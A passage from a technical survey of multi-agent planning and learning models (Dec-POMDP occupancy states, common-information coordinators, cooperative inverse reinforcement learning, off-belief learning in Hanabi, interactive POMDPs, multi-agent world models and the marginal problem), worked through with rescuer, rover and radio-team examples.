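The optimal value is a piecewise-linear and convex function of the occupancy state. Under any fixed plan for the remaining steps, the expected reward is an average weighted by the entries of the occupancy state, so it is linear in that state. The optimal value is the maximum over all such plans. POMDP solvers use the same property, and Dibangoye and colleagues adapt one of them to teams.

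The method still takes a lot of computation because the occupancy state grows with the number of possible histories. If the two agents in the tiger problem listen ten times, they can hear about a million combinations of sounds, and the occupancy state has about two million entries.

Tracking occupancy states instead of past policies can greatly reduce the number of cases to consider, because many past policies lead to the same distribution. Oliehoek's version leaves actions out of the histories, which loses nothing when policies are deterministic. After one step of the tiger problem, the nine possible past joint policies produce only two distributions, one if both agents listened and another if either opened a door and restarted the problem. After three steps, about 4.8 million past policies produce 4,520 distributions. On a hotel benchmark, about 59,000 past policies at step two produce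 only four distributions, but on a firefighting benchmark all 729 produce different ones. Pruning a search by using these shared distributions let Oliehoek solve a five-step version of the hotel problem on which the search had previously run out of memory. The pruning does not address the search's main bottleneck, so the gains depend heavily on the problem.

### Common information and the coordinator

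The occupancy state assumes that the agents share nothing during the task. In practice they often share something, such as the light on the radios. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, built a method around this common information, meaning what every agent knows and knows that the others know. In their model, each agent has a private observation and a private memory, and the agents add data to a shared memory by a fixed protocol.

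Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Good actions depend on private information that the coordinator lacks, so it gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each possible private history. With the light as common information and a penalty of −20, the coordinator would prescribe "follow your signal" to both rescuers on relay nights and "enter the left door" on other nights.

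Since it is the only decision-maker, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the global state and everything the agents hold privately, so its belief is

$$\Pi_t(s, p_1, \dots, p_n) = P(s, p_1, \dots, p_n \mid c_t)$$

where p₁, …, pₙ are the agents' private observations and memories and cₜ is the common information. If the agents share nothing, cₜ is empty and this belief is the occupancy state. If they share everything, nothing private remains, prescriptions reduce to ordinary actions, and the coordinator's problem is the MPOMDP.

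The coordinator is fictitious, but Nayyar and colleagues show that the agents can reproduce any coordinator's strategy, because each agent sees the common information and can work out which prescriptions the coordinator would issue. Conversely, the coordinator can imitate any set of strategies the agents might use. The two problems therefore have the same best value.

Every agent can hold the coordinator's belief while the team is acting, and if they all know the joint strategy, they all hold the same one. The beliefs they form from their private histories may still differ, as the rescuers' do when their signals conflict. The shared belief is about the state and what each agent might privately know. It is less informed than the pooled belief because it leaves out the information the agents have kept private.

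An agent acting alone cannot replace the common information with the shared belief. If a teammate's strategy uses details that the belief leaves out, the agent may need those details to predict the teammate's actions. Nayyar and colleagues prove that all the agents can switch to the shared belief together without losing value.

In Nayyar and colleagues' model, the agents' observation noise is independent, so the global state is a shared latent cause of their current observations. The reduction would also work if the noise were correlated between agents at the same step, provided the noise at each step were independent of everything earlier.

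Each rescuer sees a light and a signal, which have four possible combinations, so each rescuer has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules and the two together have 256 joint rules. A coordinator who sees the light can treat the two kinds of night separately. Each kind has only the 16 joint policies of the original rescue to evaluate, so there are 32 in all instead of 256. Nayyar and colleagues use the same figures for a general problem with binary variables.

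The number of prescriptions per agent is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible private histories, so the computation grows steeply with the amount of information the agents keep private. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents with four possible private observations and three actions have 81 prescriptions each, or 6,561 pairs. In another, three agents with eight observations and four actions have 65,536 each, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations for a single step of the coordinator's problem. The method is practical mainly when the agents share most of what they observe. For instance, if they share everything after a fixed delay, each agent's private history never covers more than that delay.

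### When only the human knows the goal

In one class of problems, almost everything is common information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot that must help a human when only the human knows the reward function. The two receive the same reward, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The robot therefore learns about the goal by watching the human, and the human has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot.

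Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a Dec-POMDP, and a general solver would have to plan for every private history. But the only private fact is the goal, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a coordinator to reduce the problem to a POMDP whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a goal. With 100 world states and 10 possible goals, there are 1,000 such pairs, however long the task lasts. The robot's belief about the goal is then a sufficient statistic. The human sees everything the robot sees and can therefore compute this belief too, so the human can act optimally knowing only the goal, the current world state and the robot's belief.

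The number of prescriptions is still large, because a prescription for the human assigns an action to every possible goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this number grows exponentially with the number of goals. With three actions, there are 59,049 prescriptions for ten goals and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human values each paperclip at w and each staple at 1 − w. Only the human knows w, which lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

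If w is 0.52, a human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot infers that w is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75 and it makes 90 paperclips. Together they earn 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot knows this means the human values both about equally, the robot makes 50 of each and they earn 51. The human does best to make one of each whenever w is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), even though this never makes the human's own two items worth more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, in an optimal pair of strategies, the human does not always act as if the robot were absent.

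The robot must know which strategy the human is using. If it expects the teaching strategy, but a human with w = 0.52 does not use it and makes two paperclips, the robot will wrongly conclude that w is above 0.55 and make 90 paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their optimal pair assumes perfect coordination before the human learns the goal, and that a real system would have to deal with uncertainty about the partner's strategy.

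### Reading a partner's actions

Suppose the rescuers take turns, and rescuer 2, who has a right signal, sees rescuer 1 enter the left door. What rescuer 2 should now believe depends on rescuer 1's policy.

| Rescuer 1's policy | What entering the left door reveals | Rescuer 2's belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| follow the signal | a left signal | 0.5 |
| always enter the left door | nothing | 0.2 |
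| do the opposite of the signal | a right signal | 0.059 |

The door, the prior, the accuracy of the signals and rescuer 2's evidence are the same in every row. Two rescuers who disagree about that policy can therefore hold incompatible beliefs even though they share one global state. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that the value of continuing from a given private history is not well defined until one specifies the policies that led to it.

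Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has become the standard test of this problem. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they must play cards of each colour in ascending order. They share a limited supply of hints, each telling another player which of that player's cards have a certain colour or number. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents trained together by reinforcement learning could score reasonably well, but that their policies were unreliable with unfamiliar partners. Training agents together, called self-play, lets them settle on private conventions. As Hu and colleagues explain, a hint that a card is green might also come to mean that the card can be played now, which an agent from a different training run would not know.

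Hu and colleagues' remedy is to separate the policy an agent uses to interpret the past from the one it expects everyone to follow in future. An off-belief learner treats past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, and chooses its new policy π₁ on the assumption that all future actions will come from π₁. If θᵢ is the agent's private history, its value is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\theta_i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

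Here τ is a complete course of events, including the hidden parts, and B is the belief about it that follows from θᵢ if everyone has been playing π₀. If π₀ chooses actions at random, the agent learns nothing from a partner's choice about what the partner knows, but it still uses whatever its observations show directly, such as the colour named in a hint. Hu and colleagues call the resulting belief a grounded belief.

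In the turn-taking rescue, rescuer 2's grounded belief in "left" stays at 0.2 after rescuer 1 enters the left door. Rescuer 2 expects −6 from joining rescuer 1 and −2, the penalty, from splitting up, so it splits. The team averages 5.36, the same as when the rescuers choose simultaneously. If rescuer 2 knew that rescuer 1 was following its own signal, rescuer 2's belief would be 0.5, and it would expect 0 from joining and join. The team's average would then rise to 6, which is as high as a planner who sees both signals can get.

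Hu and colleagues recover some of this information by repeating the procedure. A second-level agent interprets past actions as if they came from the first-level policy. In the rescue, the first-level policy is to follow the signal, so rescuer 2 at the second level infers correctly and the team averages 6.

The method differs from the older idea of finding the best response to a random partner, because an agent that expects its partner to act randomly has little reason to use a turn to inform it. Hu and colleagues also prove that their procedure has only one result for a given starting policy and amount of randomness in action choice, so independently trained agents should end up with the same policy. In Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, the first-level agents scored 20.92 without any conventions. They also cooperated better than earlier methods did with a policy trained to imitate human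 play, and higher-level agents did better still. The uniqueness result applies only to agents that use the same procedure and starting policy, and human players do not.

Researchers still use these levels to study conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) uses them to find where conventions enter a policy, but does not propose a new coordination method. *The Convention Gap* (2026) fixes the agent's belief when evaluating play between humans and AI, whereas off-belief learning constrains it during training. It cites an earlier study of 246 completed surveys in which 41% of players paired with an agent that relied on implied meaning thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% of those paired with a baseline agent.

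Another successor, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), no longer tries to do without conventions. Chirra and colleagues had language models write their policies as code and refine them using only the results of self-play. These agents achieved the best results so far on the coordination benchmarks Overcooked V2 and Yokai. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the agents human players' conventions in plain language, and the agents outperformed earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot, Will-Hanabi. The conventions give an agent part of its partner's policy, which a belief about the cards alone cannot supply. All the partners in these Hanabi tests were bots, though, and those other than Will-Hanabi learned from records of human games.

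Language models that do not share conventions can fail to coordinate even when they reason carefully. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript from a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT 5.2 held a playable red 1 and a useless second yellow 1, which an earlier hint had identified as a 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1", which covered both cards, expecting GPT 5.2 to play the newly identified one. GPT 5.2 instead assumed that both cards were playable, as they would be under a common human convention, and played the older one, which was the duplicate. The hint was true, but the players disagreed about what giving it implied. This single transcript does not show how often such failures happen.

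### Sharing enough to make planning tractable

Rescuer 2's difficulty disappears if it also receives rescuer 1's signal. If that signal is left and rescuer 2's own is right, rescuer 2's belief is 0.5 under every policy in the table, because rescuer 1's action reveals nothing more about the door. An information structure specifies who knows what and when. Control theorists call it quasi-classical if every agent knows the information available to anyone whose earlier actions influenced that agent, and strictly quasi-classical if every agent also knows those actions.

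Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, examine when this property makes planning tractable for a team that must also decide what to share. Each agent incurs a penalty for sharing information beyond what a fixed protocol already provides. Under some further conditions, they prove that in a strictly quasi-classical team the coordinator's belief does not depend on the agents' past strategies. A planner can then compute that belief once for each piece of common information instead of considering every possible past strategy. Conversely, they prove that if the coordinator's belief is independent of past strategies and no agent forgets anything, the structure is strictly quasi-classical, apart from events of probability zero.

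More sharing can make the problem harder. Suppose rescuer 1's choice of door did not affect rescuer 2, and rescuer 1 then announced the choice without revealing the signal behind it. How rescuer 2 should interpret the announcement would depend on rescuer 1's policy, and the structure would no longer be quasi-classical. Liu and colleagues therefore do not let agents share actions that do not affect the state. They let agents share private information, but require them to decide what to share from common information alone, because otherwise the decision would itself be a signal. They also require the agents' joint observations to distinguish between any two different beliefs about the state, even when any one agent is left out. They show that dropping any one of these conditions can make the problem intractable in general.

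Agents that share everything still face a POMDP, which is hard to solve in the worst case. Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the team's joint observations are informative enough that, whenever two beliefs about the state differ, the observations they predict differ by at least a fixed fraction of that difference. They also assume that the coordinator can choose the best prescriptions for a single step in polynomial time. Under these assumptions, a near-optimal strategy can be found for several sharing protocols in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The general conditions do not require the state to be a shared latent cause of the observations, although some protocols need extra structure in how the observations arise.

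Liu and colleagues tested their method on the two-agent tiger problem and on a 3 × 3 grid. The agents always shared their information after a one-step delay and could share more for a penalty. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1 and a ten-step horizon, teams on the tiger problem averaged 3.31 with no extra sharing, 3.69 after a penalty of 0.01 for each additional item, and 3.87 when they shared everything without penalty. On the grid, teams averaged 0.73 with no extra sharing and 1.03 with the 0.01 penalty per item, but only 0.15 when they shared everything. Extra information cannot reduce the best achievable score, so the low average reflects what the algorithm learned from a larger body of shared data.

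## Models that give each agent its own hidden variables

In a Dec-POMDP, everything the team observes depends on one global state. Other models give each agent its own hidden variables, which generate only that agent's observations. For example, two rovers far apart on Mars might each have a position and a battery level that the other never senses. Such agents may have little to disagree about, and it is not always clear what a belief for the whole team would be.

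Physicists use a similar phrase for nearly the opposite idea. A "local hidden variable" model, of the kind John Bell studied in the 1960s, explains correlated measurements at two distant sites by a variable λ that both sites received from a common source:

$$P(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2) = \sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda)\, P(o_1 \mid a_1, \lambda)\, P(o_2 \mid a_2, \lambda)$$

"Local" means each site's result depends only on λ and the measurement chosen there. Because both sites share λ, and their results are independent once it is known, λ is a shared latent cause, like the victim's door in the rescue.

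### Factored models

A modeller can create agent-specific variables by dividing the global state into parts, so that s = (s₁, s₂). Goldman and Zilberstein say that the transitions are independent if each agent's part changes only in response to that part and that agent's own action:

$$T(s, a, s') = T_1(s_1, a_1, s_1')\; T_2(s_2, a_2, s_2')$$

Two rovers driving over separate ground satisfy this condition, but two rovers pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides do not. If the observations are also independent in Goldman and Zilberstein's strict sense, each agent's observations depend only on its own part of the state and its own action, and the agents affect one another only through the shared reward.

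If the parts also start out independent, the pooled belief is the product of each agent's belief about its own part. The agents' beliefs are trivially compatible, because no two agents have evidence about the same thing.

The shared reward can still make one agent's best action depend on what the other does. Suppose each rover learns privately whether drilling at its own site would cost 2 or 8, with equal probability, and the two costs are independent. The team earns 10 for a soil sample, and a second sample adds nothing. If each rover drills only when its cost is 2, the team gets a sample with probability 0.75 and incurs an average total cost of 2, so its average net reward is 5.5. If one rover always drills and the other never does, the average is 5. A planner who knew both costs would send the rover with the lower cost and average 6.5.

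The rovers' costs are independent, but each rover's best rule depends on the other's rule. A rover should drill even at a cost of 8 if its teammate never drills, and should rest if its teammate always drills. If each sample earned a separate reward of 10, the problem would split into two single-agent problems. Goldman and Zilberstein credit Becker and colleagues (2003) with the first algorithm that finds optimal policies for independent agents whose joint reward can be more or less than the sum of their separate rewards.

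Independence makes planning easier if the agents' combined observations also reveal the global state. Rover 2's observations carry no information about rover 1's part, so if the two observations together reveal both parts, rover 1's observation must reveal its own part. Rover 1's belief about rover 2's part then depends only on the time and on rover 2's policy, which rover 1 knows from the planning stage. Rover 1's history can't improve this belief, so it needs to remember only its current part and the time.

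On a grid of 25 cells over ten steps, a policy that depends only on the agent's current cell and the time step is a table of 250 entries. A policy that depended on the whole sequence of observations could need 25¹⁰ entries, or about 95 trillion. Because the tables are small, an algorithm can check the value of a proposed joint policy in polynomial time, and planning is NP-complete instead of NEXP-complete. It remains NP-hard because even a single round of decisions by two agents is NP-hard in general. If the team has only one goal state and every action carries the same penalty, each agent can take the shortest route to its own part of the goal, and planning takes polynomial time.

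Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence lowers the complexity when the combined observations do not reveal the state. They also assumed that every change in the world results from the agents' actions, which excludes outside events such as weather. If a dust storm could strike both rovers, a rover that saw dust would learn something about its teammate's situation, and the storm would be a shared cause that the factored model leaves out.

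Some factored models allow links between neighbouring agents. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) gives each agent its own state and uses three graphs to record whose states affect whose, who observes whom, and whose actions affect whose reward. In its example of a building with a thermostat in each zone, heat passes through shared walls, but each thermostat measures only its own zone. If a zone cools unexpectedly fast, its thermostat can infer that the next zone is cold, so one agent's observations can give information about another's state.

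Syed and Bai identify the set of agents whose information each agent needs to evaluate its actions exactly. With three steps left, a thermostat needs information from zones up to three walls away, so over a long horizon the set can cover the whole building. They prove that training on this set's information alone gives less variable estimates of how to improve the policies than training on every agent's information. When the set is large, they use only part of it, which made learning faster in their tests with many agents.

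The reward can have a local structure even when the state does not. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, write the team's payoff as a sum of local payoffs that each depend on a few agents. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, but a payoff that is a sum over nine neighbouring pairs can be specified with 81 numbers. On a firefighting task in which each agent sees only nearby houses, their approximate method handled 1,000 agents, whereas earlier Dec-POMDP methods had not gone beyond 20.

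### Interactive POMDPs

All of these factored teams need a designer who plans or trains the agents' policies for a common goal. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) developed the interactive POMDP for agents that plan separately and may have conflicting goals. Agent i's hidden variable consists of the physical state s and a model m of the other agent j. The model may be simple, for example one in which j chooses its actions at random, or it may be one in which j has its own beliefs and rewards and acts optimally on them.

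After taking an action and receiving an observation, agent i updates its belief about both members of the pair:

$$b_i'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s,\, m} b_i(s, m) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m)\, T_i(s, a, s')\, O_i(s', a, o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s', a, o_j)\, \mathbf{1}\big[m' = u(m, a_j, o_j)\big]$$

Agent i has not seen j's action or observation, so it sums over both. The function u gives j's new model after j updates its beliefs. One agent's action can affect the physical state and the other agent's observations and reward, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can observe or directly change another's model.

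Agent i's model multiplies Oᵢ by Oⱼ, which makes the two agents' observations independent given the new physical state and the joint action. The physical state is therefore a shared latent cause within that model, but agent j may use a different model.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define beliefs in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about the other agent's level-0 model, and so on. Their example is a version of the tiger problem in which each agent has its own payoff and may hear a creak when the other opens a door. Listening for the tiger is again accurate with probability 0.85, and opening either door moves the tiger at random.

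Suppose both agents start at 0.5, both listen, and agent i hears a growl on the left and no creak. At level 1, agent i gives the left door a probability of 0.85. It also gives probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 to j having heard a growl on the left, and so leaning left too, and 0.255 to j having heard one on the right. At level 2, agent i models j as reasoning about i in the same way. If j heard the growl on the left, j gives probability 0.745 to i's leaning left, and otherwise 0.255. Agent i is certain that it leans left itself, but it expects j to give this a probability of 0.745² + 0.255² = 0.62 on average.

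Reasoning about the other agent improves predictions of what that agent will do. In one of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's cases, agent i begins with no idea what j believes. After one round of listening, i assigns probability 0.966 to j listening again, whereas a level-0 agent would still assign 0.8. The prediction matters because the growls heard so far become useless if j opens a door.

To predict agent j perfectly, agent i would have to model j's model of i, which would contain i's model of j, and so on without end. No computer could carry out this reasoning in full, a limit that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to the halting problem. They therefore stop the nesting at a fixed level, which makes the computation finite, but the agent may then mispredict someone who reasons more deeply. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a problem with l levels requires solving on the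 order of Mˡ single-agent POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

In the two-rescuer example, the result depends heavily on what a level-0 rescuer assumes about the colleague. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is −20 and a level-0 rescuer assumes that the colleague picks a door at random. Its best response is to follow its own signal. A level-1 rescuer expects this and also does best to follow its own signal, and the same holds at every higher level. Two such rescuers average −0.4, and adding levels does not get them the 0 they would receive by agreeing beforehand on a fixed door. If level 0 instead assumed that the colleague always enters the left door, every level would choose the left door.

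Stopping at a fixed level can also make the agents' beliefs incompatible. If both agents reason at level 1, each is certain that the other is at level 0, and both are wrong. With a common prior that gave the actual situation any probability, each would have some doubt. An interactive POMDP therefore represents each agent's belief about the world and the other agent, but no team belief.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) adds that nested reasoning worsens two existing difficulties for planners, the size of the belief space and the growth in the number of policies with the horizon. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track beliefs by sampling at every level of nesting. Sampling beliefs does not by itself reduce the number of policies to consider, but they report that their full approach also substantially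 eases the growth in policies, without removing it.

### Learned world models

When the transition function and observation kernel are unknown, a neural network can learn from recorded experience to predict what will happen. Such a network is called a world model. Agents can practise in the futures it predicts instead of in the real environment, which is known as learning in imagination. Researchers differ on whether a world model for a team should keep one latent state per agent or a single global state.

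In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), each agent's latent state has a memory and a random part. The network updates the memory using the previous actions and latent states of the agent and of the teammates that agent attends to. It infers the random part from the agent's observation during real experience and predicts it from the memory during imagination. The agent's latent state alone generates its predicted observation. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) gives every agent a separate world model and links them by messages, an approach related to collective predictive coding.

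Separate models can each predict their own agent's signals accurately and still misrepresent how the signals are related. Suppose each rescuer's world model learns, correctly, that a left signal arrives half the time, but neither model has a variable for the door that both signals depend on. If the two models generate signals independently, the signals match 50% of the time, whereas real signals match 68% of the time. Rescuers who practised on these generated signals would think that following them splits the pair up 50% of the time, when it really does so 32% of the time.

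*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) addresses a related problem in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat tasks in which a separate agent controls each unit. Whether an enemy survives depends on the whole team's choice of target, so no unit can predict it from its own action alone. During training, a joint predictor therefore takes every agent's latent state and action and predicts a compressed version of each agent's next observation. Each agent's own model then processes this prediction as if it were a real observation. When the team acts, each agent runs its own model without the joint predictor.

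With little experience, this method matched or beat the strongest competing world model on four of eight SMAC tasks. It won 66% of battles on one very hard map, compared with 50% for its competitor. On a map where units must repeatedly strike and retreat, it won only 74%, compared with 96%. The competitor also combines separate agent models with a shared model of the environment, so the results do not show whether a single global state would do better.

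Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, argue that earlier world models such as MAMBA and MARIE predict each agent's observations and add communication or aggregation between agents, whereas a Dec-POMDP's dynamics describe how the global state changes. Their model, DIMA, predicts the next global state directly. It starts from random noise and refines the prediction in steps, each using the current state and one agent's action. Training shuffles the agents' order so that it should not matter. A separate network then turns the predicted state into an observation for each agent.

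Zhang and colleagues tested DIMA on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. The table gives average final scores after one million steps of real experience.

| Task | DIMA | MARIE | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 4,881 | 4,471 | 1,314 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 6,370 | 4,045 | 2,813 |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | 5,643 | 1,738 | 1,848 |
| Walker, three agents | 4,084 | 604 | 466 |

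DIMA's advantage on the two-agent Ant is smaller than the variation between training runs, but it is large elsewhere. Dividing HalfCheetah among six agents instead of two lowered DIMA's score by 11% and MARIE's by 57%. This fits the argument that separate models perform poorly when agents are closely coupled.

However, DIMA also trains on recordings of the true global state and uses a different type of network. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of feeding actions into a global model and found similar scores, with less variation for DIMA's. Both versions used the global state, so the comparison cannot show how much of DIMA's advantage comes from that state.

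Models without a single global state have also improved. On SMAC, the model in *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) beat both MAMBA and MARIE when experience was scarce, though MARIE did slightly better on some hard maps with more training. Neither this comparison nor the one by Kaplowitz and colleagues includes DIMA, which was tested on continuous robot control instead of SMAC.

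Recordings of the true state are often unavailable. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, instead infer a single latent state from all the agents' recorded observations and actions. They assume that the agents' next observations are independent given this state and the joint action, which makes the state a shared latent cause. Their method scored highest on eight of twelve sets of recorded robot data and second on the other four. None of the methods they compared it with keeps a latent state for each agent, so this result also doesn't show whether a shared latent state works better than separate ones.

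Their assumption is also stricter than assuming a factorised kernel in a Dec-POMDP, because it conditions on the state before the world changes instead of after. Suppose an unpredictable gust slams a door and both rescuers may hear it. What they hear can be independent given that the door has slammed, but it is correlated given only the state before the gust, and the model cannot represent that correlation.

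Agents can hold different beliefs when they act even if the world model contains a global state. DIMA's agents choose actions from their own observations, and those of Xiong and colleagues from their own histories. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) objects that work on multi-agent world models often avoids the problem of partial observability by assuming shared latent states or centralised imagination. *GlobeDiff* (2026) addresses this problem with a trained network that infers the global state from local observations while the agents act, but agents with different observations can still infer different states.

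The table compares the Dec-POMDP with the three alternatives. Its last row covers only learned models that keep a latent state for each agent.

| Model | What generates agent i's observations | How agents affect one another | Team belief | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-POMDP | the global state and joint action, through a joint kernel | through the state, the observations and the shared reward | one pooled belief about the global state | compatible beliefs and joint planning, if all know the model and policies | planning is NEXP-complete |
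| Factored, fully independent | agent i's part of the state and its own action | only through the shared reward | a product of separate beliefs | planning is NP-complete if joint observations reveal the state | no common events, such as weather |
| Interactive POMDP | the physical state and joint action, according to agent i's model | through the physical state, the observations and each agent's own reward | none | agents can plan separately and have different goals | nesting must stop somewhere; beliefs may be incompatible |
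| Learned, one latent state per agent | agent i's latent state | through messages, attention or a joint predictor | a set of latent states that need not describe one world | needs no hand-written model or recorded global state | correlations between agents, unless extra links restore them |

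## When separate descriptions fit one shared cause

Agents that each have their own hidden variable may still share a global state. Suppose two rovers each have dust on their solar panels, and neither can sense the other's. If the two amounts of dust have a joint probability distribution, a modeller can treat the pair as one global state. If each rover's readings also depend only on its own dust, with independent noise, then the readings are independent given the pair, so the pair is a shared latent cause. This holds even if the two amounts are correlated, perhaps because one storm dusted both rovers.

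This bundling relies on the joint distribution, which cannot be determined from two models that each describe one rover. The product of the two models always fits them, but so do many other joint distributions. The rescuers' separate world models in the previous section had this problem, since neither described how often the two signals match. With three or more overlapping descriptions, there may be no joint distribution that fits them all.

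### The trivial common cause

If the agents' observations do have a joint distribution, they also have a shared latent cause, whatever the world is like. Take λ to be the complete list of observations, (λ₁, λ₂). Then

$$P(o_1, o_2) = \sum_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2} P(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)\; \mathbf{1}[o_1 = \lambda_1]\; \mathbf{1}[o_2 = \lambda_2]$$

Given λ, each observation is certain, so the observations are independent. For the two rescuers, λ has four values, one for each pair of signals, with probabilities 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34. The same construction works for the single radio relay. It also works for Cartwright's factory, where a record of what came out would screen off the chemical from the pollutant, though nobody would call the record a cause.

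The claim that some observations have a shared latent cause therefore has content only if it also restricts the cause. One possible restriction is on the number of values the cause can take. Ten rescuers' signals have 1,024 possible combinations, so an unrestricted joint distribution has 1,023 adjustable numbers. If a single cause, which of two doors is the right one, accounts for all the dependence between the signals, 21 numbers are enough. One is the prior for the door, and the other 20 are each rescuer's accuracy for each door. Most distributions over ten signals do not have this form, so data could show that no two-valued cause explains them.

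Some patterns of observations have no shared cause smaller than the trivial one, which records what every agent observed. Suppose three agents each observe a bit, the number of 1s is always even, and the four combinations that satisfy this are equally likely. Any two of the bits are independent. But a cause that makes all three independent once its value is known has to determine every bit, because if it left one uncertain, the number of 1s would sometimes be odd. So it needs at least four values, one for each combination.

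A modeller can also require the cause to persist over time. If two rescuers each receive ten two-valued signals, about a million combinations are possible, and the trivial cause needs a separate value for each one. The door still has only two values, and a belief about it helps to predict the eleventh signal.

The shared cause also must not depend on what the agents choose to measure. This restriction is decisive when the agents choose their own measurements, and makes no difference when they only receive observations.

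### Three agents who always differ

Suppose three field teams each keep their radio on channel 0 or channel 1. Each pair of teams has concluded from its own contacts that its two radios are always on different channels. Each pair assigns probability 1/2 to the first radio being on 0 and the second on 1, and probability 1/2 to the reverse.

When two of these beliefs concern the same team, both give each channel a probability of 1/2. But no joint distribution over the three radios produces all three beliefs, because with only two channels, at least two of the radios must share one. *On Random Classical Marginal Problems with Applications to Quantum Information Theory* (Jha and Nechita, 2024) uses this example to introduce the marginal problem, which is to determine when distributions over overlapping groups of variables all come from one distribution over all the variables.

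The pairs need not differ every time for the beliefs to clash. Let d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ be the probabilities that each pair differs. In any joint outcome, the three bits are either all the same, so that no pair differs, or split two against one, so that exactly two pairs differ. The number of differing pairs is never more than 2, so its average is at most 2 as well. That average is the sum of the three probabilities:

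$$d_{12} + d_{13} + d_{23} \le 2$$

If all three pairs differ at the same rate, that rate is at most 2/3. It equals 2/3 exactly when the six combinations in which the bits are not all equal each have probability 1/6. The three pairs therefore cannot all differ at a rate of 0.7, though any one pair can.

Teams 1 and 3 can differ only if at least one of them differs from team 2, so d₁₃ is also at most d₁₂ + d₂₃, and the same holds for the other pairs. When each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, these three inequalities and the earlier limit are the only conditions. Rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 fit together, but rates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 do not. Three rates picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 fit together with probability 1/3.

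Pairs that count how often they differ over the same set of nights can't break the inequality, because every night contributes either no differing pairs or two. They can break it when they learn from different nights, or when each pair trains its own model. The three pairs' beliefs are then incompatible, and a Dec-POMDP with a known joint policy can't generate them because it defines one distribution over everything. Comparing the radio teams' beliefs two at a time doesn't reveal this incompatibility, whereas in the earlier example, comparing the two rescuers' models was enough to reveal their disagreement about the relay's accuracy.

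In *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011) prove that distributions agree on their overlaps exactly when they all follow from one joint table whose entries add up to 1 but may be negative. In the three-bit example, the table gives each of the six mixed combinations a weight of 1/4 and each of the two combinations with equal bits a weight of −1/4. The weights add up to 1, and every pair of bits always differs. Real probabilities cannot be negative, so agreement on overlaps does not guarantee compatibility.

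### When agreement on overlaps is enough

Suppose teams 1 and 3 have never compared radios, so only two pairs have beliefs. Their beliefs always fit together if they agree about team 2. One joint distribution that works is

$$P(o_1, o_2, o_3) = \frac{P(o_1, o_2)\; P(o_2, o_3)}{P(o_2)}$$

This formula makes teams 1 and 3 independent given team 2. If each of the two pairs differs with probability 0.7, teams 1 and 3 differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. In other joint distributions that fit the same pairs, this probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, show that the formula gives the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit, meaning the one that adds the least information to what the two pairs specify.

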